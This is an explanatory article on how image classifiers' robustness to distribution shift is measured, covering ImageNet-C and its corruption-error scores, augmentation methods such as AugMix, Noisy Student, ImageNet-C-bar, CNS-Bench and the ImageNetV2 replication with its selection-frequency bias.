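# Measuring robustness to distribution shift, and whether more benchmarks help

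## What distribution shift is and how a model is tested for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital might buy a program that finds tumours in tissue slides but was trained on slides from other hospitals. A model is robust to distribution shift if it still works on the new data. Researchers measure robustness with benchmarks, each of which has a fixed set of test data and a fixed scoring rule. Many of the best-known benchmarks test image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture, and most of these benchmarks build on a single dataset, ImageNet.

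### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, of which 120 are breeds of dog. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) how they queried image search engines for each class name, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. The dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The team checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only 5 labelling mistakes. Because the organisers keep the test labels private, other researchers usually score their models on the validation images instead, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does.

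A modern classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pixel values go in and a probability for each of the 1,000 classes comes out; the class with the highest probability is the answer. Training runs through the labelled images in small batches. For each batch the training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct class a low probability, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The aim is a low average loss over all n training images,

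(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and f the model. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. A plainer name is ordinary training: minimising average error on the pooled training data, with no special robustness method.

A model can score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, so developers test it on images they held back. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard deviation of this score as at most √(0.25/n) for n test images. For 50,000 images, that is about 0.2 percentage points, so the random choice of images has little effect on the score. The formula assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the model. If developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its score on the same images,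 the score can rise without a matching improvement on new images. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

Even a clean held-out score estimates performance only on the population that supplied the images. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an anecdote about a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on held-out images from the same engine but failed in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to find that texture. The held-out images had the same texture, so they could not expose the problem.

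No amount of in-distribution testing can guarantee that a classifier will work after a shift. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs perfectly, but in the later data the labels are swapped while the pictures stay the same. The classifier is now always wrong, and nothing in the pictures reveals the change. So nobody can build a robust classifier without some assumption about how the later data relate to the training data. Benchmark designers have to choose that assumption, usually that a competent person would still give the same label. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets from hospitals, wildlife cameras and other working settings, built an assumption into its selection rule. Each shift had to lower models' performance, and the training data still had to contain something models could learn from to handle it.

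### Kinds of shift

One way to sort distribution shifts is by what changes between training and test. In the most familiar kind, covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y | x), the distribution of labels given the input, stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs faces covariate shift when it has to classify cartoons of them.

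The proportions of groups in the data can also change while the groups themselves stay the same, which is called subpopulation shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the training data as a weighted mixture of K groups, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and the later data as the same groups with different weights, Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). In a hypothetical example, a model is right on 95% of cases from a group that makes up 90% of the data, and on 50% of cases from the remaining 10%, so its average accuracy is 90.5%. If the two groups become equally common, the average falls to 72.5%, although accuracy within each group is unchanged. For this reason researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which gathers 29 shifted datasets, uses the worst subgroup as the test set for this kind of shift.

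Real cases mix the two. In a satellite image dataset that Koh and colleagues adapted, the test images come from later years than the training images, which changes the inputs. The score also depends on how the model does in each region of the world, and some regions are scarce in the training data.

Shifts also differ in where the test data come from. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if somebody modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images. Using a program to add fog to photographs creates a synthetic shift, while using photographs from another country creates a natural one. Even a cartoon of a strawberry counts as natural, because the cartoonist did not draw it by altering a test photograph.

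Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control. The experimenter decides how much fog to add to an image, changes nothing else, and keeps the original label. But deployed classifiers don't usually encounter artificial fog. Natural shifts are closer to what they encounter, but several things usually change at once, and the new images need new labels. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the shift or worse labels. Taori and colleagues therefore restricted their natural test sets to ones whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier should show no substantial drop in accuracy. Researchers have disagreed about whether success on altered images carries over to unaltered ones, which can only be settled by experiment.

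### Adversarial examples are a different test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a change that people can hardly perceive, which they found by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe such inputs in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as the product of small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a picture of a panda. People can't tell the altered copy from the original, but the network labels it as something else.

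Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two kinds of test side by side in symbols. For ordinary damage such as blur or snow, they take the average accuracy over a set C of corruptions c:

E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ).

For adversarial robustness the average gives way to a minimum over every small change δ within a budget b:

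min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

The δ in the second formula is chosen for the specific classifier being tested, unlike the corruptions in the first. A model that fails on one noise pattern in a million has close to perfect average accuracy under noise, but an attacker who can find that pattern can still make it fail.

Taori and colleagues reasonably class adversarial examples as synthetic shift, since somebody altered the image. ImageNet-A is a borderline case because it consists of unaltered web photographs, but its makers kept only those that one particular network had misclassified. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer theoretical and experimental evidence that errors on adversarial images and errors on randomly noisy images are two manifestations of one phenomenon. If they are right, work on one should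 help with the other. Adversarial tests still measure how a model performs against an opponent, while tests of other shifts measure how it performs when circumstances change.

### Why robustness has no single obvious test

In-distribution accuracy is well defined because a researcher can hold back some data, run the model on it and count the correct answers. Robustness has no such standard procedure, because "data unlike the training data" covers indefinitely many distributions. For image distortions alone, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) describes the number of possibilities as "literally unlimited". A researcher has to pick some distributions to test, and once the choice is known, a method can be tuned to those shifts without becoming robust to others.

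*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly this can mislead. The researchers sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and chair, and distorted the pictures in a dozen ways. People in a laboratory saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category. Three well-known networks of the time, trained on clean pictures, did worse than the people on nearly all the distortions. Networks trained directly on a distortion beat the people on that distortion, including uniform noise (a random amount added to each pixel). But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and looks much like uniform noise to people, did no better on uniform noise than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 categories.

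If uniform noise had been the only benchmark, the network trained on it would have seemed more robust than humans. The human results also suggest that the task is possible. People have seen fog and snow before, but they coped better than the networks even with the stranger computer-made distortions in these experiments, which they had hardly ever seen. The natural precaution is to test a method on many kinds of shift, preferably ones its designers did not train for. This makes it harder to overfit to one shift, but researchers still have to decide which shifts to include.

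### The gap

Suppose the test data are settled. The simplest summary of a model's robustness is the gap: in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy, where shifted accuracy is the accuracy on the test set that differs from the training data. A small gap sounds like a good thing, and often is, but it can belong to the less useful model. Taori and colleagues invent a pair to make the point:

| | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap |
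|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Anyone who had to deploy one of these models would choose B, which is more accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues still want to call A more robust, because its accuracy drops much less when the data change, and whatever makes the drop smaller might be worth adding to a better model. Both judgments are reasonable, but they answer different questions, so they need separate measures. For example, a program that picks one of the 1,000 classes at random has no accuracy gap between balanced test sets, but it is right only 0.1% of the time.

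A model can have a smaller gap between two test sets and still make more errors on both. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) compared error on ordinary photographs with error on paintings, toys and other renditions of the same 200 classes. A standard network misclassified 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56.0 points. A version trained to resist adversarial examples had the smallest gap in the comparison, 43.5 points, but the highest error on both the photographs (25.1%) and the renditions (68.6%).

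Researchers therefore devised scores that adjust for a baseline. Mean corruption error compares a model's errors on corrupted images with those of an older network. Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

### Four families of remedy

Developers have four broad options for making a model more robust. The crudest is to train a larger model, with more layers or parameters, on the same data. They hope the extra capacity will produce features that remain useful when conditions change.

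Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the training examples, without changing the model's design. An alteration can be as simple as adding noise. AugMix chains simple operations, such as shifting the image and reducing its range of colours. Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of an artwork, so that texture becomes a poor guide to what the object is.

Pretraining adds a different sort of data by training the model on a large general dataset before the task itself. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two versions, one using roughly 14 million labelled images, about ten times the usual ImageNet training set, and the other using about a billion Instagram pictures and their hashtags. Pretraining makes it harder to tell what counts as a shift. Instagram contains plenty of drawings and cartoons, which ImageNet's makers had told their workers to leave out, so a test on drawings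 may not be much of a shift for a model pretrained on Instagram.

The remaining family changes the architecture or the training objective. Self-attention layers help a network relate distant parts of an image. A changed objective might minimise the error on the group where the model does worst instead of the average error, or encourage the model to use features that look the same whichever hospital a slide came from. The families overlap. Training on adversarial examples changes the objective, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as data augmentation.

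How we judge these remedies depends on two unsettled questions. The first is what a robustness score measures. A score can rise because a model copes better with change, but also because the model is more accurate everywhere or has already trained on similar data. The second is whether more benchmarks bring more progress. Koh and colleagues regard datasets as catalysts for research, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the field needed more of them to test its methods properly. Taori and colleagues also wanted more evaluation on natural shifts, but expected that the field would also need new algorithmic ideas.

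## ImageNet-C and simulated image damage

ImageNet-C measures how well a classifier classifies damaged images, such as noisy, blurred or badly compressed ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it in 2019 by applying 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and keeping the original labels. This gave them 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million test images, all examples of synthetic shift.

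### The design and the rules

The 15 kinds of damage, which Hendrycks and Dietterich call corruptions, fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in photographs taken in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete units; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise.
- Blur: a lens out of focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, and a camera that moves rapidly towards the object.
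- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. For example, each picture gets its own fog cloud. The severities range from damage that hardly matters to damage that almost destroys the picture.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on ImageNet's training images and any other datasets they like, but not on the test corruptions, so that models aren't tuned to the test. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. Researchers who do train on the test corruptions should say so. For tuning a method, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changes in colour saturation.

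Some forbidden distortions closely resemble permitted ones. Developers are allowed to train on uniform noise but not on Gaussian noise, although the two differ only in how the random amounts are distributed.

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) explains the design of ImageNet-C. A fixed set of corruptions stops researchers from picking the ones on which their own method does best, or from changing the test between papers. A large set is harder to game and helps weed out less useful methods. Using ImageNet also let him and Dietterich compare existing models without training new ones, because many researchers had already trained models on it.

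### Corruption error, with and without the head start

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(f, s, c) for the percentage of images that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

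CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Researchers usually express it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

A second score looks only at the errors that the damage adds. It subtracts the model's error on clean images, E(f, clean), at each severity:

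Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

In an invented example for fog, a model gets 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the images wrong as the fog thickens, and AlexNet gets 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% wrong. The model's corruption error is 300/420, or 71%. Suppose the error rates on undamaged images are 24% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet. Subtracting these from each of the five fog error rates leaves totals of 180 for the model and 202.5 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 180/202.5, or 89%.

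The model looks much better on the first score because its error on clean images was already 19.5 points lower than AlexNet's, and the corruption error includes that gap at every severity. Suppose fog raises the error of both models by the same amount, an average of 40.5 points. The model's average error in fog is then 64.5% and AlexNet's is 84%, which gives a corruption error of 77%. The relative corruption error is 100%, because it compares only the error that fog adds.

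Something close to this happened between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became a standard baseline. The following figures come from Hendrycks and Dietterich:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
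| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, networks improved steadily on mCE but got slightly worse on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed. In the lower rows, DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from more parts of the network, did better on both scores. DenseNet-121 did so despite making more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images. Larger versions of the same design also did better.

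ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105.0 averages very different results. Its relative corruption error was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for stretching. It lost far less accuracy than AlexNet when the lighting changed, but far more when stretching moved small regions of the picture out of place.

mCE is the better guide for choosing a model to deploy, and relative mCE is better for judging whether a change to a network made it less sensitive to damage. Relative mCE is a ratio of gaps, so it shares the gap's weakness. Random guessing would have a relative mCE of about zero, although its mCE would be about 129, close to the worst possible.

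Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unequally. AlexNet got 56.5% of the images wrong under brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. An improvement of one percentage point therefore lowers a model's corruption error by 1.8 points on brightness but only 1.1 points on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work, but a different one would weight the corruptions differently and could change the order of two models with similar scores.

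### AugMix

Researchers soon had methods that moved the score a lot. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, started from the problem that a network trained on a fixed distortion tends to memorise it. Their answer was to give the network a fresh mixture of mild alterations each time it sees a picture. The procedure for one picture is as follows:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture.
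2. Run the original picture through each chain separately.
3. Blend the three results into one picture, with random weights.
4. Blend that picture with the original, again with a random weight.

The blending keeps the result recognisable. A long chain of operations gives variety too, but the picture soon stops looking like anything real.

AugMix also changes the training objective. The training program makes two altered versions of each picture and penalises the network if its predictions for the three versions differ:

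loss(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀; p₁; p₂).

Here p₀ is the set of class probabilities that the network gives the original image, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for its two altered versions, y is the correct label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average, and is zero when all three are identical.

For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues took the operations from an earlier method, AutoAugment, and removed the ones that overlapped with ImageNet-C: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. They also used no noise or blur. They ran many of their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in 10 classes, and CIFAR-10-C, its damaged counterpart. AugMix cut the average error of four network designs on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%.

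The gain on ImageNet was smaller but still substantial. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s with and without AugMix. The average error on ImageNet-C was 49.2% with AugMix and 58.1% without it. These are plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's.

### Noisy Student and the training rule

A much larger drop came from adding data. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet and used it to label pictures from a pool of 300 million unlabelled ones. They kept the 81 million pictures that the teacher labelled with reasonable confidence, then trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on these and ImageNet together. The teacher had labelled clean pictures, but the student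 had to reproduce the labels from altered ones, with random parts of its network switched off during training. The student then became the next teacher, and the team ran the cycle three times.

The final network got 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images right and had an mCE of 28.3. The best earlier score had been 45.7.

Hendrycks objected that Noisy Student broke ImageNet-C's training rule. It trains with a few augmentations that overlap with the test corruptions, so he thought its score was somewhat inflated. The overlap comes from RandAugment, which Xie and colleagues used to alter their training images and which draws on AutoAugment's operations. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed contrast and brightness from that same list before building AugMix. He still welcomed the paper because he thought it showed that more data greatly improves robustness.

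The objection applies more to the absolute score than to the comparison with a network trained without a teacher. In a separate experiment with smaller networks, Xie and colleagues also used RandAugment on the baselines. If they did the same for their largest baseline, the overlap would have helped both networks.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

A method's mCE depends heavily on its backbone, the network to which researchers apply the method. Xie and colleagues applied Noisy Student to a very large one, EfficientNet-L2. Without extra pictures or a teacher, that network had an mCE of 47.5, against 76.7 for ResNet-50. Noisy Student lowered this to 30.0. The backbone thus accounted for 29.2 of the 46.7 points between ResNet-50 and the final network. A reader who compared Noisy Student's score with that of an augmentation method on a ResNet-50 would wrongly credit Noisy Student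 with the improvement that came from the larger network.

ImageNet-C scores also depend on image size. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the benchmark in two sizes, 224 and 299 pixels across, and the scores in the last paragraph are for the smaller one. On the larger images, EfficientNet-L2's mCE was 42.5, five points lower, and Noisy Student's was 28.3. The earlier record of 45.7 was for the smaller images, on which Noisy Student improved on it by 15.7 points. The headline figures give an improvement of 17.4 points because they compare that record with Noisy Student's score on the larger images.

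Even the way images are stored can change the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. Mintun and colleagues corrupted the images in memory and skipped the compression, which they warn can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. Their ordinary ResNet-50 got 58.1% of the damaged images wrong, while the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested got 61.0% wrong, according to Xie and colleagues. Compression may account for only part of this 2.9-point difference, because the two networks also had different training settings. But the difference is about as large as the 3.1-point benefit of AutoAugment in Mintun and colleagues' experiments. A claim that a method lowers the error by two or three points therefore needs a baseline from the same code.

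### Do the gains carry over to other damage?

ImageNet-C can represent image damage in general only if a model that improves on its 15 corruptions also improves on others. Experiments from before the benchmark existed gave reason to doubt this. Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on salt-and-pepper noise did not help it with uniform noise, and that training on a variety of distortions was not enough by itself to help with a new kind of noise. They trained one network on every distortion in their set except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each network learned to handle all eight distortions it was trained on, but classified only between 11% and 14% of images correctly on the noise it had missed. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70%.

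Mintun and colleagues examined methods that had done well on ImageNet-C. They suspected that leaving the test corruptions out of training, as AugMix does, might not keep the training images from resembling the corrupted test images. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on blends of altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. None of the networks had trained on blur. Those trained on shifted or otherwise geometrically altered copies still did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The geometric changes probably helped because several shifted copies of a picture, laid on top of each other, look like a blurred picture.

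To test this more widely, they needed a number for how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They took a network trained in the ordinary way and read off its last hidden layer, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a class. The average change that an alteration t causes in those numbers, over a sample of pictures, is the alteration's feature vector f(t). Their measure, the minimal sample distance, is

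min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖,

where A is a large random sample of the alterations that the training method can produce and the average runs over random versions of the corruption.

They used the minimum distance because a few similar training examples seem to be enough to keep error low, an effect that an average distance would not capture. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

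They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, networks trained with alterations more similar to the corruption tended to make fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the 10 that lay furthest from ImageNet-C by a related measure. The new set is called ImageNet-C-bar, after the line over the C in its name. It includes bright sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and patterns of waves. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would find the new set about as hard as the old one, and fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation method did. These were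 the average errors of ResNet-50s:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over baseline, old set | Gain over baseline, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

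The clearest case is Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the image. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions it kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about 60%.

ImageNet-C-bar is no harder than ImageNet-C in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and three did better on the new corruptions than on the old ones. One of the five, a small version of Noisy Student, beat a plain network of the same design by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. The smaller lead on ImageNet-C-bar fits Hendrycks's complaint about overlap, though one pair of small networks is weak evidence.

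ImageNet-C-bar has only 10 corruptions, and the result depends on which ones are included. Without the checkerboard corruption and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than the baseline, while AugMix would still have been about three points better. The distance measure is also sometimes wrong. It placed that noise far from impulse noise, although the two are conceptually similar and every augmentation method helped with that noise.

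Mintun and colleagues measured the similarity of alterations inside a trained network, where alterations that look alike to people can differ. Their finding that similar alterations help each other is therefore compatible with that of Geirhos and colleagues, in which training on one kind of noise did not help with another that looks much like it to people. A researcher cannot safely judge by eye whether the alterations used in training are too similar to those in the test.

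Mintun and colleagues suggest treating augmentations as a training set and corruptions as a test set. On this view, ImageNet-C has only 15 test items, and researchers have been choosing methods by their scores on all of them. The usual remedy would be to keep some corruptions back for a final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose well.

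Augmentation is still useful. AugMix and DeepAugment helped with corruptions chosen to be unlike the old ones, and methods that produce a wider range of alterations generally kept more of their gains. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a wider range is more likely to include something close to the new damage. These results don't show whether augmentation also helps with natural shifts.

### Severity as a sliding scale

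An mCE averages over severities as well as kinds of damage. In the fog example, the model's errors rose from 40% to 80%. A model that got 60% wrong at every severity would have the same total of 300 and so the same corruption error. If both had a clean error of 24%, the first model's errors would rise steadily as the fog thickened, while the second's would jump to 60% in the lightest fog. An operator who expects only light fog should prefer the first model, but couldn't learn this from the score.

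Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a benchmark around this problem. They generated their pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text descriptions, and used 14 shifts that are hard to simulate with a simple filter. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as heavy snow and sandstorms. For each shift and each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a small set of adjustments to the image generator's parameters. The generator then runs with parameters

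θ + s × Δ,

where θ stands for the original parameters, Δ for the adjustments and s for the severity. Raising s gradually adds more snow, say, to the same scene. They switch the adjustments on only after the first quarter of the generation process, when the generator has settled the layout of the picture.

A sliding scale of severity let researchers record each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets it wrong. With simulated snow, failures built up gradually as severity rose. With the cartoon style, many pictures failed at about the same severity, perhaps because the classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

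The ranking of models could also change with severity. Dünkel and colleagues compared several network designs on the painting style. A standard vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and relates them by self-attention, lost less accuracy than the other designs when the style was faint and more when it was strong. In the cartoon style, the order of the models stayed the same at every severity. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each severity, not only an average.

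ImageNet-C's five severities would allow part of this analysis, since anyone can report the five error rates separately. CNS-Bench adds finer control and more realistic changes, but generated pictures bring problems of their own. At high severity the generator may produce a picture that no longer shows the object, so that a "wrong" answer is reasonable. Dünkel and colleagues therefore built an automatic filter to remove such pictures. In their hand-labelled test, it wrongly discarded 12% of the valid pictures, compared with 36% for an earlier kind of filter, which often discarded the hard ones and so made classifiers look more robust than they were. A check with human viewers suggested that about 1% of the final pictures showed the wrong thing. The generator was also trained on pictures in which snow tends to appear with other things, so adding snow may also change other parts of the picture.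 Dünkel and colleagues accept that they cannot always attribute a classifier's failure to the shift they meant to test.

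## ImageNetV2 and how robustness is separated from accuracy

ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 ordinary photographs, unlike ImageNet-C and CNS-Bench, whose images were altered or generated by a program. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected the photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating, as closely as they could, the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They wanted to test for adaptive overfitting, not to create a shift. Researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 images for almost ten years, and if this had led to overfitting, models would do worse on new images of the same kind.

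Every model scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the pattern of the drops did not look like overfitting, and researchers have argued about the cause since. The drops were also so regular that Taori and colleagues could base a measure of robustness on them.

### Collecting the test set again

The new photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and dated from about the same period as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and selected the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

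The grids also contained some of ImageNet's validation pictures, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new pictures with about the same distribution of selection frequencies as the validation pictures. For instance, if 30% of the validation pictures of teapots had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, three of the ten new ones would too. Finally, they themselves checked the new pictures and removed any with wrong labels.

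These are some of their results:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line describes the relation well, with both accuracies in percent:

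new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Each point of accuracy gained on the original validation images went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. This is evidence against adaptive overfitting, which should have caused a larger drop in accuracy on the new images for newer models, because they come from more rounds of tuning on the original ones. But Recht and colleagues could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point.

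They suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. To find out how much the choice of pictures mattered, they built two more test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
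| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website. Average accuracy was still 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest, which is roughly the range of accuracy among nearly all the networks newer than AlexNet.

### Biased selection

By this logic, the matched set should have been about as easy as ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is.

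They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that happened to land heads all ten times. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

Unlike the Flickr candidates, ImageNet's pictures had already been selected once for quality. If a candidate and an ImageNet picture both had a measured selection frequency of 0.75, the candidate was therefore more likely to be a poorer picture whose ten workers had overrated it by chance. Matching the scores let too many of these pictures into ImageNetV2.

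Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Suppose the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. ImageNet's frequencies follow a similar curve, tilted towards higher values. With n workers per picture, the matched set is then a mixture:

- a share n / (n + a + b) with the distribution the researchers wanted
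- a share (a + b) / (n + a + b) with that of the unfiltered candidates.

If a and b are both 2 and there are ten workers, the unfiltered share is 4/14, or 29%. More workers would shrink the share, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers and paid them more. But ImageNet now had the higher frequency, as expected from the coin example. The original data provide similar evidence. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with the judgments of five workers instead of ten, which makes the scores noisier, the models' average drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

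They then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the pictures by the new scores cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Scores from forty workers are still somewhat noisy, and a standard correction for this reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model, which estimates the true frequencies behind the noisy scores, gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

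The correction also changed the slope of the line from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. This weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments, because a gain in accuracy on ImageNet no longer clearly comes with a larger gain on new images. A slope near 1 is still no evidence that newer models have overfitted more. Engstrom and colleagues think other biases may explain some of the remaining 3.6 points, such as differences in how strict workers are, which their correction does not account for.

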